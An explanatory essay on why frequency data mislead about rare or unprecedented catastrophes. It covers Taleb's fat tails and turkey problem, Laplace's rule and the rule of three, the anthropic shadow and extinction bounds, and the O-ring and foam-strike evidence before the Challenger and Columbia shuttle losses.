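# Fat tails, black swans and the limits of frequency data for unprecedented catastrophes

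## What the argument says and the terms it uses

People usually start estimating how likely a disaster is by counting past ones: crashes per flight, epidemics per century, accidents per year of running a reactor. Several writers argue that this method fails for disasters that are very large and very rare, or that have never happened, and that it mostly underestimates the danger. People have applied the argument to banks, pandemics, wars, reactors and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who became a professor of risk engineering, is its best-known advocate and illustrates it with a story about a turkey.

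*The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) describes a turkey that people feed for 1,000 days. Each feeding adds to the bird's evidence that humans care about its welfare, so its confidence is highest on the evening of day 1,000. They kill it on day 1,001, as Thanksgiving approaches. Taleb had bankers in mind. A friend of his had bought a package of subprime mortgage loans because thirty years of history showed the trade to be safe. People now use the name "turkey problem" for the error of treating a run of good days as evidence of safety when the process behind them leads to disaster.

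Bertrand Russell used an earlier version of the bird example in 1912, in the chapter *On Induction* of *The Problems of Philosophy*. In his version, the man who has fed a chicken every day of its life finally wrings its neck. The problem goes back to David Hume, who asked in 1739 what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. The philosopher Leah Henderson explains the difficulty in *The Problem of Induction*, using Hume's example of bread. Bread has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to do the same, and that expectation assumes that nature will carry on as before. Logic alone cannot prove the assumption, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because every argument from experience already relies on it.

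Hume's doubt about induction applies equally to everything, so it gives nobody a reason to fear a reactor more than a loaf of bread. Taleb asks a narrower question: how much of what happens in the world comes from a few extreme events, and how badly people predict when extreme events dominate. In a footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, he asks readers not to confuse this with the philosophers' question of whether an exception is possible.

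### The vocabulary

Frequency data are counts of how often an event has happened over a stated number of trials, years or uses, which is called the exposure. A count means little without the exposure. Zero accidents in ten thousand years is much stronger evidence that accidents are rare than zero accidents in ten years. Taleb, as a trader, tends to use "exposure" for what a person stands to lose.

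A probability distribution gives the chances of outcomes of every size, and its tail is the part that covers the largest and rarest. The tail is thin if the chances shrink so fast with size that extreme cases hardly affect the total, and fat if they shrink slowly enough for a single event to outweigh all the others combined. The standard model of a fat tail is the power law, under which doubling the size always divides the chance of exceeding that size by the same factor.

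*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) compares height with wealth. If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely explanation is that each is 2.05 metres tall, not that one is ten centimetres tall and the other four metres. If two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely explanation is that one has almost all of it and the other has about a thousand dollars. Taleb calls thin-tailed domains such as height Mediocristan and fat-tailed domains such as wealth Extremistan.

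Deaths in war are distributed more like wealth than like height. In the 2008 essay Taleb suggests that a war that kills more than 5 million people should be expected to kill around 10 million or more, and one that kills more than 500 million should be expected to kill a billion or more. The numbers are rough, but they illustrate that large wars have no typical death toll in the way that tall men have a typical height. A forecaster can be right that a war is coming and still know almost nothing about how many people it will kill. Taleb notes that many people predicted the First World War but nobody predicted its magnitude.

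"Black swan" is the term whose common use differs most from its definition. In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb defines it as an event with three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to it, its effect is extreme, and people afterwards construct explanations that make it look predictable. Whether an event qualifies depends on the observer. The slaughter of a turkey is a black swan for the turkey and, as Taleb puts it in a later book, a white one for the butcher.

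Taleb insists that the idea of a black swan concerns incomplete knowledge and that fat tails only make the consequences worse, so a draw from a fat tail is not necessarily a black swan. In the glossary of *The Black Swan*, he calls events such as earthquakes and stock market crashes gray swans, because people can take them into account to some extent but cannot calculate their odds precisely. This distinction matters for unprecedented catastrophes because people can expect an event that has never happened. People have feared a large nuclear war for decades, for example, so it would be odd to say that nobody saw it coming. Most disasters that people argue about in advance are at most gray swans, since people who argue about an event already expect it in some way.

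A process is stationary if the rules that produce its events do not change over time. Throws of a die are stationary because each number is as likely on the thousandth throw as on the first. Frequency data are a safe guide to the future only when the process is at least roughly stationary. When there have been too few accidents to estimate their probability from frequency data, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They list the component failures and human errors that could combine to cause an accident, estimate the probability of each, and use those estimates to calculate the probability of the accident.

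### The argument

With these terms the argument can do without the bird:

1. For some kinds of harm, a few very large events account for most of the total.
2. Such events are so rare that a record of ordinary length will often contain none, even where the danger is serious.
3. A record without one is therefore roughly what an observer would see whether the danger is serious or slight.
4. Even a long record bears on the future only if the process behind it stays the same, and only if a disaster would have left someone to write it down.
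5. So a low count, or a count of zero, does not by itself show that the risk is low, and people who take the past frequency as their estimate will more often guess too low than too high.

It follows fairly directly from the premises that a low count does not show a low risk. The claim that people who rely on counts will mostly underestimate the risk needs a further premise, that the errors tend to fall on one side. For fat tails they usually do, because most short records miss the largest events and so give too small an average. But Taleb allows that small samples can also mislead upwards, and someone who starts counting in the year of a great disaster may well overestimate the risk.

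It does not follow that the disaster is likely. A pet parrot that has been fed for a thousand days has the same evidence as the turkey, and it may well live a long time. Only knowledge of why people keep each bird distinguishes the two cases. The record of feedings doesn't include that, so to that extent the parable is a warning about what a record leaves out.

### Four ways a record can mislead

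The premises conflate several faults that are worth separating, because a remedy for one does not help with the others.

A record may contain too few draws from the tail. Taleb estimates that it takes about 3,000 days of data to determine the frequency of an event that happens about once in 1,000 days, and 15,000 or more for one that happens once in 5,000 days. His later book describes a builder who designs a levee for the worst flood on record. That flood was itself worse than any recorded before it, so the builder's own data show that records get broken. The statistical remedy is to study how the sizes of large events are distributed and extrapolate beyond the largest, with wide margins of error.

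Sometimes a process changes when some quantity crosses a threshold, with little or no danger below it and a large danger above it. Even a long record from below the threshold doesn't show what happens above it. Taleb's criticism of the economist Ben Bernanke is close to this point. In 2004 Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, described economic life as growing more stable. According to Taleb, hidden risks were building up in the banking system throughout that calm period. Another ten quiet years would not have revealed them. Understanding the mechanism and watching the quantity that drives it does help, and in this case that would have meant looking at what the banks were holding instead of how seldom they failed.

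Survivors may be the only ones who keep records. Taleb calls the missing records "silent evidence". Bookshops stock plenty of books on how to make a million and hardly any on how to lose one, and the only good popular book he found by someone who had lost a fortune was self-published and out of print. This bias can be corrected by counting everyone who tried to make a fortune, including those who failed. No such correction is possible for a disaster that would leave no one alive, because any observer's record of their own past must be one of survival.

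Finally, an accident can happen in a way that nobody modelled. In August 2007 *The Wall Street Journal* quoted a financial economist who was surprised that markets had just gone through events that "would happen once in 10,000 years". Taleb points out that this figure could not have come from the economist's own experience, so it must have come from a model. A model counts only the possibilities its makers included, and a PRA's total likewise leaves out any combination of failures missing from its list. More precise estimates for the listed items do not fix this. The useful checks come from outside the model: comparing its predictions with actual accidents, studying near misses (dangerous faults that did not lead to disaster), and keeping a safety margin for whatever the list omits.

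The turkey in the parable has many days of feedings to count, but the process changes, and no bird from last year's flock survives to warn it. If it had counted what happened to earlier turkeys instead of its own feedings, it would have had excellent frequency data showing the danger. The butcher knows what happened to those turkeys, which is presumably why he is not surprised. The parable is therefore a weaker argument against counting in general than it appears, and works better as an argument against counting the wrong thing.

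### The objection

An obvious objection is that the argument proves too much. Every bridge, vaccine and kitchen appliance has a clean record for some imaginable catastrophe. If a clean record never counts as evidence of safety, the argument applies equally to all of them and doesn't help us decide which to worry about.

Russell saw that his chicken example could threaten induction in general. He wrote in *On Induction* that without some principle that lets us learn from repetition, we have no reason to expect the sun to rise or to think bread more nourishing than a stone. He also defended the people who believed that all swans were white. Their inference from the swans they had seen "might be a perfectly sound argument", and the later discovery of black swans does not show that it was unreasonable. Someone who also knew how much colour varies within animal species would have had grounds for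 doubt, but that doubt would have rested on an additional fact.

Taleb's 2008 essay divides decisions into four boxes. He thinks standard statistical methods work well in most of them, especially where tails are thin, but fail in the box where tails are fat and the size of the event matters as well as whether it happens. When he does not know what kind of tail he faces, he treats it as fat, on the principle that "You need evidence of safety" and not evidence of danger, just as people decline to play Russian roulette without asking for proof that the gun is loaded. The difficulty is that the tail of almost anything new is unknown, so this rule could put almost everything new in the box where standard methods fail.

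Taleb defended the rule to Joseph Walker, in *Meditations on Extremistan*, by arguing that a single huge event can refute a thin-tailed model, whereas a quiet period is consistent with a fat-tailed one. This is right, but it is close to the critic's complaint, because it means that a quiet period alone can never rule out fat tails. Taleb relies instead on knowledge of the mechanism. Biology rules out a person 500 kilometres tall, while nothing comparable limits a price, and contagion multiplies as it spreads. Such knowledge is close to Russell's additional fact about the colours of animals, and it narrows the argument considerably, but it leaves open the cases in which nobody understands the mechanism well enough to rule anything out.

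The critic is also right that a clean record is some evidence of safety. Its strength depends on the exposure and on how rare the disaster would be if the danger were real. If the process has stayed the same, ten thousand years without a disaster are very strong evidence against a rate of one a century, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in a million years.

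## What a record without a catastrophe can prove

The oldest formula for estimating a probability from a record without failures is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace used it to calculate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has always risen so far. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown probability p of success, that the trials do not influence one another, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the first trial. Under these assumptions, after n successes in a row, the probability that the next trial also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

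A process with success chance p produces n successes in a row with probability p^n, so a long run of successes shifts weight towards high values of p. The average of p under the new weights is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/2 before any trial, 2/3 after one success and 11/12 after ten.

After 1,000 feedings, Laplace's rule gives Taleb's turkey a 1,001/1,002 chance that tomorrow goes well and a 1/1,002 chance that it does not. The rule is less reassuring over longer periods. On the same assumptions, the chance of m further good days after n good days is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is 1,001/2,001 for another 1,000 days. A turkey that used the rule would therefore expect only about even odds of living as long again as it already had, but it would have no reason to single out day 1,001.

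The rule fails here because it assumes that every day carries the same chance of slaughter. People were fattening the turkey for a set date, so its chance of slaughter was close to zero on day 500 and close to one on day 1,001. The rule uses only the number of feedings, so more feedings would have lowered the estimate further. The same rule does well when applied to earlier turkeys instead of days. After fifty turkeys, all killed by Thanksgiving, it gives a 51/52 chance that the next one will be too.

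The estimate also depends on the starting assumption about p. Laplace's treats all values as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives the turkey a 1/2,002 chance of disaster, about half of Laplace's figure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly noninformative priors can give conflicting advice when the event has never occurred, and argues for building existing knowledge into the prior.

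### The rule of three

Without choosing a prior, we can still ask how high the risk could be before a clean record becomes surprising. If each trial has a chance p of disaster, the probability that n independent trials all pass without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. If p were any higher, more than 95% of records that long would contain at least one disaster.

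Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read of complication rates of zero, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has lost nobody in 100 operations can exclude a death rate above about 3%, but not a lower rate that would still alarm most patients. The limit is 3 in 1,000 for the turkey and about 12% for the 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster.

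The rule of three does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below 3/n, because that claim would again require a prior. Nor is the limit a best estimate, and using it as one out of caution can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an old operation has a known death rate of 1% and a new one has had no deaths in 50 patients. The rule gives the new operation an upper limit of 6%, and a committee that compared 6% with 1% would reject it even though none of its patients had died.

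*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that this pessimism compounds when people add several such limits together. If ten safety devices are each tested 1,000 times without a failure, the rule gives each one a limit of 0.3%, and those limits sum to 3%. But if the ten failure rates added up to 3%, the tests would have produced about 30 failures. The proper 95% limit for the sum of the rates is 0.3%.

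### How much exposure a very low rate needs

The rule of three also gives the number of trials needed to exclude a given failure rate. An engineer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to exclude a rate above one in a thousand, and about 3 million to exclude a rate above one in a million. Some equipment in civil aircraft must have a catastrophic failure rate below one per billion hours. Testing to that standard would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine.

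Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examine what this means for computers that control aircraft, trains and reactors. They do not consider the billion-hour requirement excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They question whether anyone could know that a program met the requirement.

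If a program's failure rate is constant and an observer has no prior opinion about it, the chance that the program runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of doubling the record is therefore always one half, as in the turkey example. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the testers must already have seen a billion, which is about 114,000 years.

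An engineer who already trusts the program can end up more confident. Littlewood and Strigini worked through a case in which the program must have an even chance of lasting a million hours, but the budget allows only a thousand hours of testing. One engineer who put that chance at 50% after the test had to put it at about 46% beforehand, so the test added only about four percentage points.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for confidence in other kinds of evidence and did not find much. A development method that has succeeded in ten projects out of ten has, by Laplace's rule, a chance of 11/12 of succeeding in the next, which is far too low. Two teams can write separate versions of a program so that one works when the other fails, but both versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A formal proof applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may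 be wrong. Combining these kinds of evidence helps a little. They concluded in 1993 that nobody yet had a way to show that a system built on complex software met these reliability requirements.

Exposure adds up across copies, so a large fleet can accumulate a billion hours in a reasonable time, but only after passengers have been flying in it for years.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded that the basic message of their earlier work still held after some twenty years. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the main doubt was now whether the test equipment could be trusted. They also clarified that how much anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available about it, because some readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system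 of an earlier reactor had been required to fail at most once in ten million demands, while that of a proposed British reactor was to fail at most once in a billion.

### Whether the danger would have shown itself by now

A decision usually depends on a comparison between a hypothesis on which the process is dangerous and one on which it is safe. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of the record on that comparison:

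odds of danger after the record = odds of danger before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed record if the process is dangerous, divided by its probability if the process is safe. A record without a catastrophe is therefore evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous process would have been likely to cause one by now.

Suppose a company has kept 200 chemical tanks of the same design on one site for ten years, and none has burst. Before seeing this record, an inspector was 90% sure that the design had a flaw that bursts one tank in 200 every year. With the flaw, the company should have seen about ten bursts in its 2,000 tank-years, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Without the flaw, a clean record is practically certain. The record therefore moves the inspector's odds from 9 to 1 in favour of the flaw to about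 2,450 to 1 against, and few people would still worry about it at those odds.

A colleague is 90% sure of a different hazard, a fire that would spread from tank to tank and destroy the whole site about once in 1,000 years. The exposure for this hazard is only ten site-years, because all 200 tanks would burn together. If the colleague is right, the chance of ten years without such a fire is e^(−0.01), or 99%. The clean record that nearly disproves the flaw therefore lowers the colleague's confidence in the fire hazard only from 90% to 89.9%. At that rate, the site would have about a 4% chance of burning down over a forty-year working life, which is high for a disaster of that size.

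For the turkey, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, because a pet bird would be fed just as reliably as one raised for slaughter. If the turkey had started with a one-in-ten suspicion that it would be slaughtered, it should have kept that suspicion to the end. Laplace's turkey grew confident only because its prior left out every hypothesis on which day 1,001 differed from the days before. The same omission would mislead anyone who faces a hazard that appears only past a threshold, or who judges the long-run dangers of AI from a few years of widely used chatbots.

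### The anthropic shadow

Nobody can find human extinction in the human past, whereas the inspector could have found a burst tank. Some writers therefore conclude that our survival shows little about how dangerous the past was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named this worry and presented a simple model of it.

Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which a very destructive event, such as a volcanic super-eruption, has a 1/2 chance of happening in a given period, and humans have a chance Q of 1/10 of surviving it. Of 1,000 planets with these chances, about 500 would have no eruption, and about 50 of the other 500 would keep their inhabitants. Survivors on only 50 of the 550 planets still inhabited, or 1 in 11, would find traces of an eruption. The true chance is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times what the survivors see. This factor grows without limit as Q falls towards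 zero, and for events that nobody survives, they write that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

They apply this to hazards that could have wiped out our species or its ancestors and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth: asteroid and comet impacts, super-eruptions, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares. However common objects 100 kilometres wide might be, no geologist will ever find that one struck the Earth within the last million years, because the impact would have left no one to find the evidence. Evidence from beyond Earth avoids this problem. For example, astronomers can count asteroids with telescopes, and our survival does not restrict which ones they can count.

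Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that all this is "essentially irrelevant to estimating risks". The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors would see if the true chance were already known to be 1/2. People who study the geological record instead know what they see and want to infer the chance. Their own survival is also evidence about that chance.

Suppose survivors look back over eleven periods, find one eruption, and compare P = 1/2 with P = 1/11, keeping Q at 1/10. Among planets that survive all eleven periods, a record with exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely if P is 1/2, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues point to. But a planet is about 280 times as likely to survive that long if P is 1/11. Together, these ratios favour P = 1/11, the observed frequency, by about 72 to 1. Ignoring survival and treating the eruptions like coin tosses gives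 the same result, because the chance of living through the one eruption is 1/10 on either hypothesis and cancels out.

Much of the worry's appeal comes from analogies, and Thomas challenges two of them. A woman fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches, so she learns nothing about small fish. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are evidence that the pond has no small ones. Similarly, a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack learns nothing about their diet, but one who picked ten people at random in their youth and found that all of them reached 100 would learn a good deal. The woman could not have caught a small fish in either case, so the difference in what she learns about the pond comes from how the sample came about.

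We did not pick the Earth at random, so we have to ask which researcher we resemble. Thomas answers by imagining an observer on Mars who would have survived any disaster on Earth. She learns everything we know about the Earth's history, and she can clearly count its long survival as evidence of a low risk. We have the same evidence about eruptions. We also know that we are the people on Earth, but it is hard to see how that could be evidence about the rate of eruptions.

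The argument assumes that we should match our beliefs to the known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever live. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers who study reasoning from one's own existence disagree about this. Anyone who takes the existence of observers as given before weighing any evidence can keep some version of the anthropic shadow. But that means setting aside a fact we know, and none of the analogies gives a good reason to do so. In Ćirković and colleagues' own model, the observed frequency is a fair guide.

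### Bounds on natural extinction

Before Thomas wrote, two groups had tried to set an upper limit on the natural risk that would hold even if the shadow were real. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, considered events that would destroy or permanently sterilise a planet, including exotic ones such as vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. They argued that the Earth's survival does not rule out such events typically happening every 10,000 years, since we may have been extremely lucky.

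Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom looked at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. None of the other planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. This test does not work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would reach us at the same moment as the light that showed it. For that case they used the date of the Earth's formation. If decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction reached them, but the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using a model of planet formation, they calculated that such catastrophes happen less than once in 1.1 billion years on average, at 99.9% confidence, or less than once in 2.5 billion years at 95%.

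In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out a mistake in the first version. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late has the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years as one that formed early. The Earth's formation date is therefore not evidence about the rate unless the catastrophe also ruins regions where no planet has formed yet, as vacuum decay does and an asteroid does not. The revised version, whose acknowledgments credit Kent and others with spotting loopholes, uses the formation date only for vacuum decay.

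Kent also disputed Tegmark and Bostrom's estimate of the risk from particle accelerators. They divided their bound by 1,000, arguing that nature produces dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, and called the resulting risk of one in a trillion a year reassuringly small. Kent replied that the factor is only 10 on sufficiently conservative assumptions, and that even a one-in-a-trillion risk is contentious when it is taken with everyone alive and all future generations.

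*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) derives its bound from the age of our species. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, humanity survives t years with probability e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The probability of surviving that long would be below 10% if the rate were above 1 in 87,000 a year (about 0.1% a century), and below one in a million if it were above 1 in 14,000 a year. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, some 2 million years ago, lowers the 10% limit to 1 in 870,000 a year. The method is the rule of three with a different cut-off, and it covers all natural causes at once, including those nobody has thought of.

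They then tested how far survivorship could have distorted these figures. In their models, humans must first become able to study their own past, through language, writing or science. If that depends on a single lucky step, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, however slow the step usually is. They rise so little because, at a high extinction rate, the few species that gained this ability would have done so early, so a history as long as ours would be unlikely.

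The bounds become uninformative only if observers take a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years to emerge, because then every observer would find a long past whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. Modern behaviour such as making art appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing varied considerably. Thomas considers the whole correction unnecessary because it treats the fact that humans became observers as background, when that fact is evidence of survival. On that view the uncorrected limits stand, and the practical difference between the two positions is small.

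Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Fossil estimates of mammal extinction rates reach about 1.8 per million species-years, well below the limit of 1 in 87,000. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. If humanity had survived by luck, one would also expect signs of near misses. The best candidate is the eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which Ćirković and colleagues say may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call that theory controversial and cite archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

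These limits hold only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. A 200,000-year record contains less than a century of nuclear weapons and no engineered pandemics, so it cannot rule out a high risk from either. It still constrains claims about old dangers that modern life has made worse. If the risk of extinction from a natural disease is now more than 1 in 1,000 a year, modern conditions such as air travel must have multiplied it at least 14-fold, or at least 870-fold under the tightest limit.

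## Successful flights before the Challenger and Columbia disasters

NASA's space shuttle flew 24 times between April 1981 and January 1986 and brought every crew home. On the 25th flight, on January 28, 1986, a seal failed in one of Challenger's booster rockets, and all seven astronauts died. The shuttle then flew another 87 times without losing a crew, until Columbia broke up during reentry on February 1, 2003, killing seven more. NASA later used thirty years of experience to estimate what the risk had been all along, so the shuttle is one of the few cases where we can compare what people inferred from a clean record with a much better informed estimate.

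### What 24 successes could show

Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about the risk of losing a shuttle by a factor of about a thousand. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers put the chance at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He pointed out that, if the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

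The successful flights could hardly settle this disagreement. If every flight carried the same risk, the chances of the record were as follows.

| Risk of loss per flight | Chance of 24 successes | Chance of 24 successes, then a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9998 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.79 | 0.0079 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.08 | 0.0080 |

The clean record was only about 1.3 times as probable on the managers' figure as on the engineers'. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally plausible should then have been about 56% confident in the managers' figure. The record was also about ten times as probable with a risk of 1 in 100 as with a risk of 1 in 10. But NASA later estimated the risk for those flights at close to 1 in 10, so any evidence the successes provided was misleading.

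With the loss of Challenger included, the record of 25 flights is almost 800 times as probable under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. It is about equally probable at failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

Solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's boosters, had a longer flight record than the shuttle itself. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied all earlier flights of these rockets and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, though probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle used two boosters, so the estimated risk per launch was about twice these rates.

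NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Carrying a crew doesn't in itself make a booster more reliable. The extra inspection might, but Feynman had already allowed for that.

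Feynman also had a better test than counting losses, which was to look for troubles and near failures. If the risk were much higher than 1 in 100,000, engineers should see these well before they lost a shuttle, whereas a risk that low would produce one uneventful flight after another. Engineers had been seeing such problems since the second flight.

### The O-rings

Workers assembled each booster from segments, which met at field joints. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The designers did not expect the gas to damage either ring. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists problems with the boosters' gas seals on 14 of the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster.

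The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988) sorts the O-ring damage from flights before Challenger into stages. It covers 23 of the 24 flights, because the boosters from one were lost at sea, and it includes the joints at the rocket nozzles as well as the field joints. Gas had eroded the primary O-ring in 24 joints. In seven of these it had also blown past the ring, and in two of those seven it had eroded the backup ring, though no backup had failed.

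The Council did not estimate the chance that an eroded backup would fail, because two cases were far too few. But the gas had got through each of the earlier stages about three times in ten. If eroded backups also failed three times in ten, two of them should have produced about 0.6 disasters in 23 flights, or roughly one in 40 flights. This calculation is crude, because most of the incidents happened in nozzle joints, which differ from field joints, and the last stage may not resemble the others. Still, it uses only damage that happened before the Challenger disaster, and it gives a risk 2,500 times the managers' figure.

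Managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, instead took the same incidents as evidence that the joint still had a working backup, because on some flights the primary O-ring had failed and the backup had sealed. These two successes were some evidence for that view, but very little, and neither involved erosion of the backup in a field joint. In July 1985 a Thiokol engineer warned that if the same damage happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held.

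Feynman most sharply criticized how officials measured their safety margin. On a flight in January 1985, gas had eroded an O-ring to one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was designed to carry. The bridge has failed to perform as designed, and it doesn't have a safety factor of three, because nobody knows how far the next crack will run.

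According to the Council's figures, gas on a flight that April eroded the primary O-ring of a nozzle joint to a depth of 0.171 inches, four and a half times the depth measured after the January flight. In experiments, O-rings had failed to seal once erosion reached 0.15 inches.

NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but analysts had made it by fitting a curve to data on a similar material. Feynman wrote of the model, "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" He noted that some data points were twice the value on the curve and others were half, so this scatter alone made erosion twice as deep as predicted unsurprising.

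### Temperature and the flights without damage

The evening before the launch, people at Thiokol and two NASA centres held a three-hour teleconference about the weather. The forecast for launch time was 31°F, just below freezing. Some participants wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Cold stiffens the rubber O-rings, so they take longer to seal.

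The participants had a chart of O-ring damage against temperature that contained only the seven flights with damage to the field joints. The flight at 53°F had the most incidents, but a flight at 75°F had the next most, so the points formed a U shape and appeared to show no effect of temperature. Thiokol told NASA that the temperature data were not conclusive and recommended launching on schedule. Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalysed the data in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), and Cherry reprints their account of the discussion in *Challenger*.

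Whoever drew the chart had left out the 16 flights without damage, believing that they added no information. All 16 had launched at 66°F or warmer. In the full record, field joints suffered damage on all four flights below 65°F but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because it uses a dividing line chosen after seeing the data, but the pattern is clear once the undamaged flights are included.

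The original reading was fragile. Cherry notes that if only one O-ring had been damaged on the 75°F flight, instead of two, the chart might have suggested the right answer even without the missing flights.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the 23 flights to estimate how the chance of damage varies with temperature, and then estimated how likely the damage was to make a joint fail. They put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F. They calculated that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%, which is still 2,000 times the managers' figure for the entire shuttle.

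No shuttle had launched below 53°F, so any estimate for 31°F depends on extending a curve 22 degrees beyond the data. The National Research Council estimated a 95% chance that gas would erode any given primary O-ring in a field joint at 31°F, with a 90% interval from 50% to almost 100%. Erosion alone would not have destroyed the shuttle. If an eroded backup ring had a one-in-four chance of failing, the Council's interval for the chance of losing at least one of the six field joints was 1% to 12%. Even the bottom of this wide range was a thousand times the risk that managers thought they were taking, although it would have been reasonable to say that the data did not prove that the joint would fail.

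### Foam strikes before Columbia

Simple counting became more useful after Challenger. NASA had lost one shuttle in 25 flights, and at that rate the chance of losing another within the next 87 was about 97%. Roger Pielke Jr., who wrote a master's thesis on the shuttle, concluded that NASA was nearly certain to lose another. In *Lost in Space*, Pielke (2024) writes that reaching this conclusion took "just history and the binomial distribution". His conclusion assumes that the repairs after Challenger had not greatly reduced the risk. If the risk had fallen to 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of another loss over the same 87 flights would have been 58%.

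By then NASA had started using probabilistic risk assessment. According to the National Academies, one assessment gave a median risk of 1 in 131 per flight, excluding meteoroids and orbital debris. By 2003 NASA stated the risk as 1 in 145. Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary* calculated that even at this rate, 113 flights had about a 55% chance of at least one loss. The chance of two or more was about 19%, so two disasters did not refute the figure either.

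As with the O-rings, there was much more to learn from the damage on successful flights. Pieces of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank during launch and hit the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. In December 1988, on the second flight after the Challenger disaster, insulation from one of the boosters struck the underside of Atlantis. It gouged about 700 of the tiles that protected the orbiter from the heat of re-entry and knocked one off, as Big Think recounts. Johnson calls this the worst tile damage until then and lists heat-shield problems on eight other flights before the Columbia disaster.

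In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell writes that when NASA invited her to study parts of the shuttle in 1988, the head of its mission-safety office and several astronauts told her they were concerned about the tiles. She says this is why she chose the tiles for her risk analysis.

Orbiters kept returning with damage that workers could repair before the next launch, and NASA came to treat foam strikes mainly as a maintenance matter. On Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam from the tank punctured the front edge of the wing. While the crew was in orbit, Boeing engineers used a computer model called Crater to predict the effects of the strike, unaware of the model's limitations. During re-entry, hot gas entered the wing through the hole.

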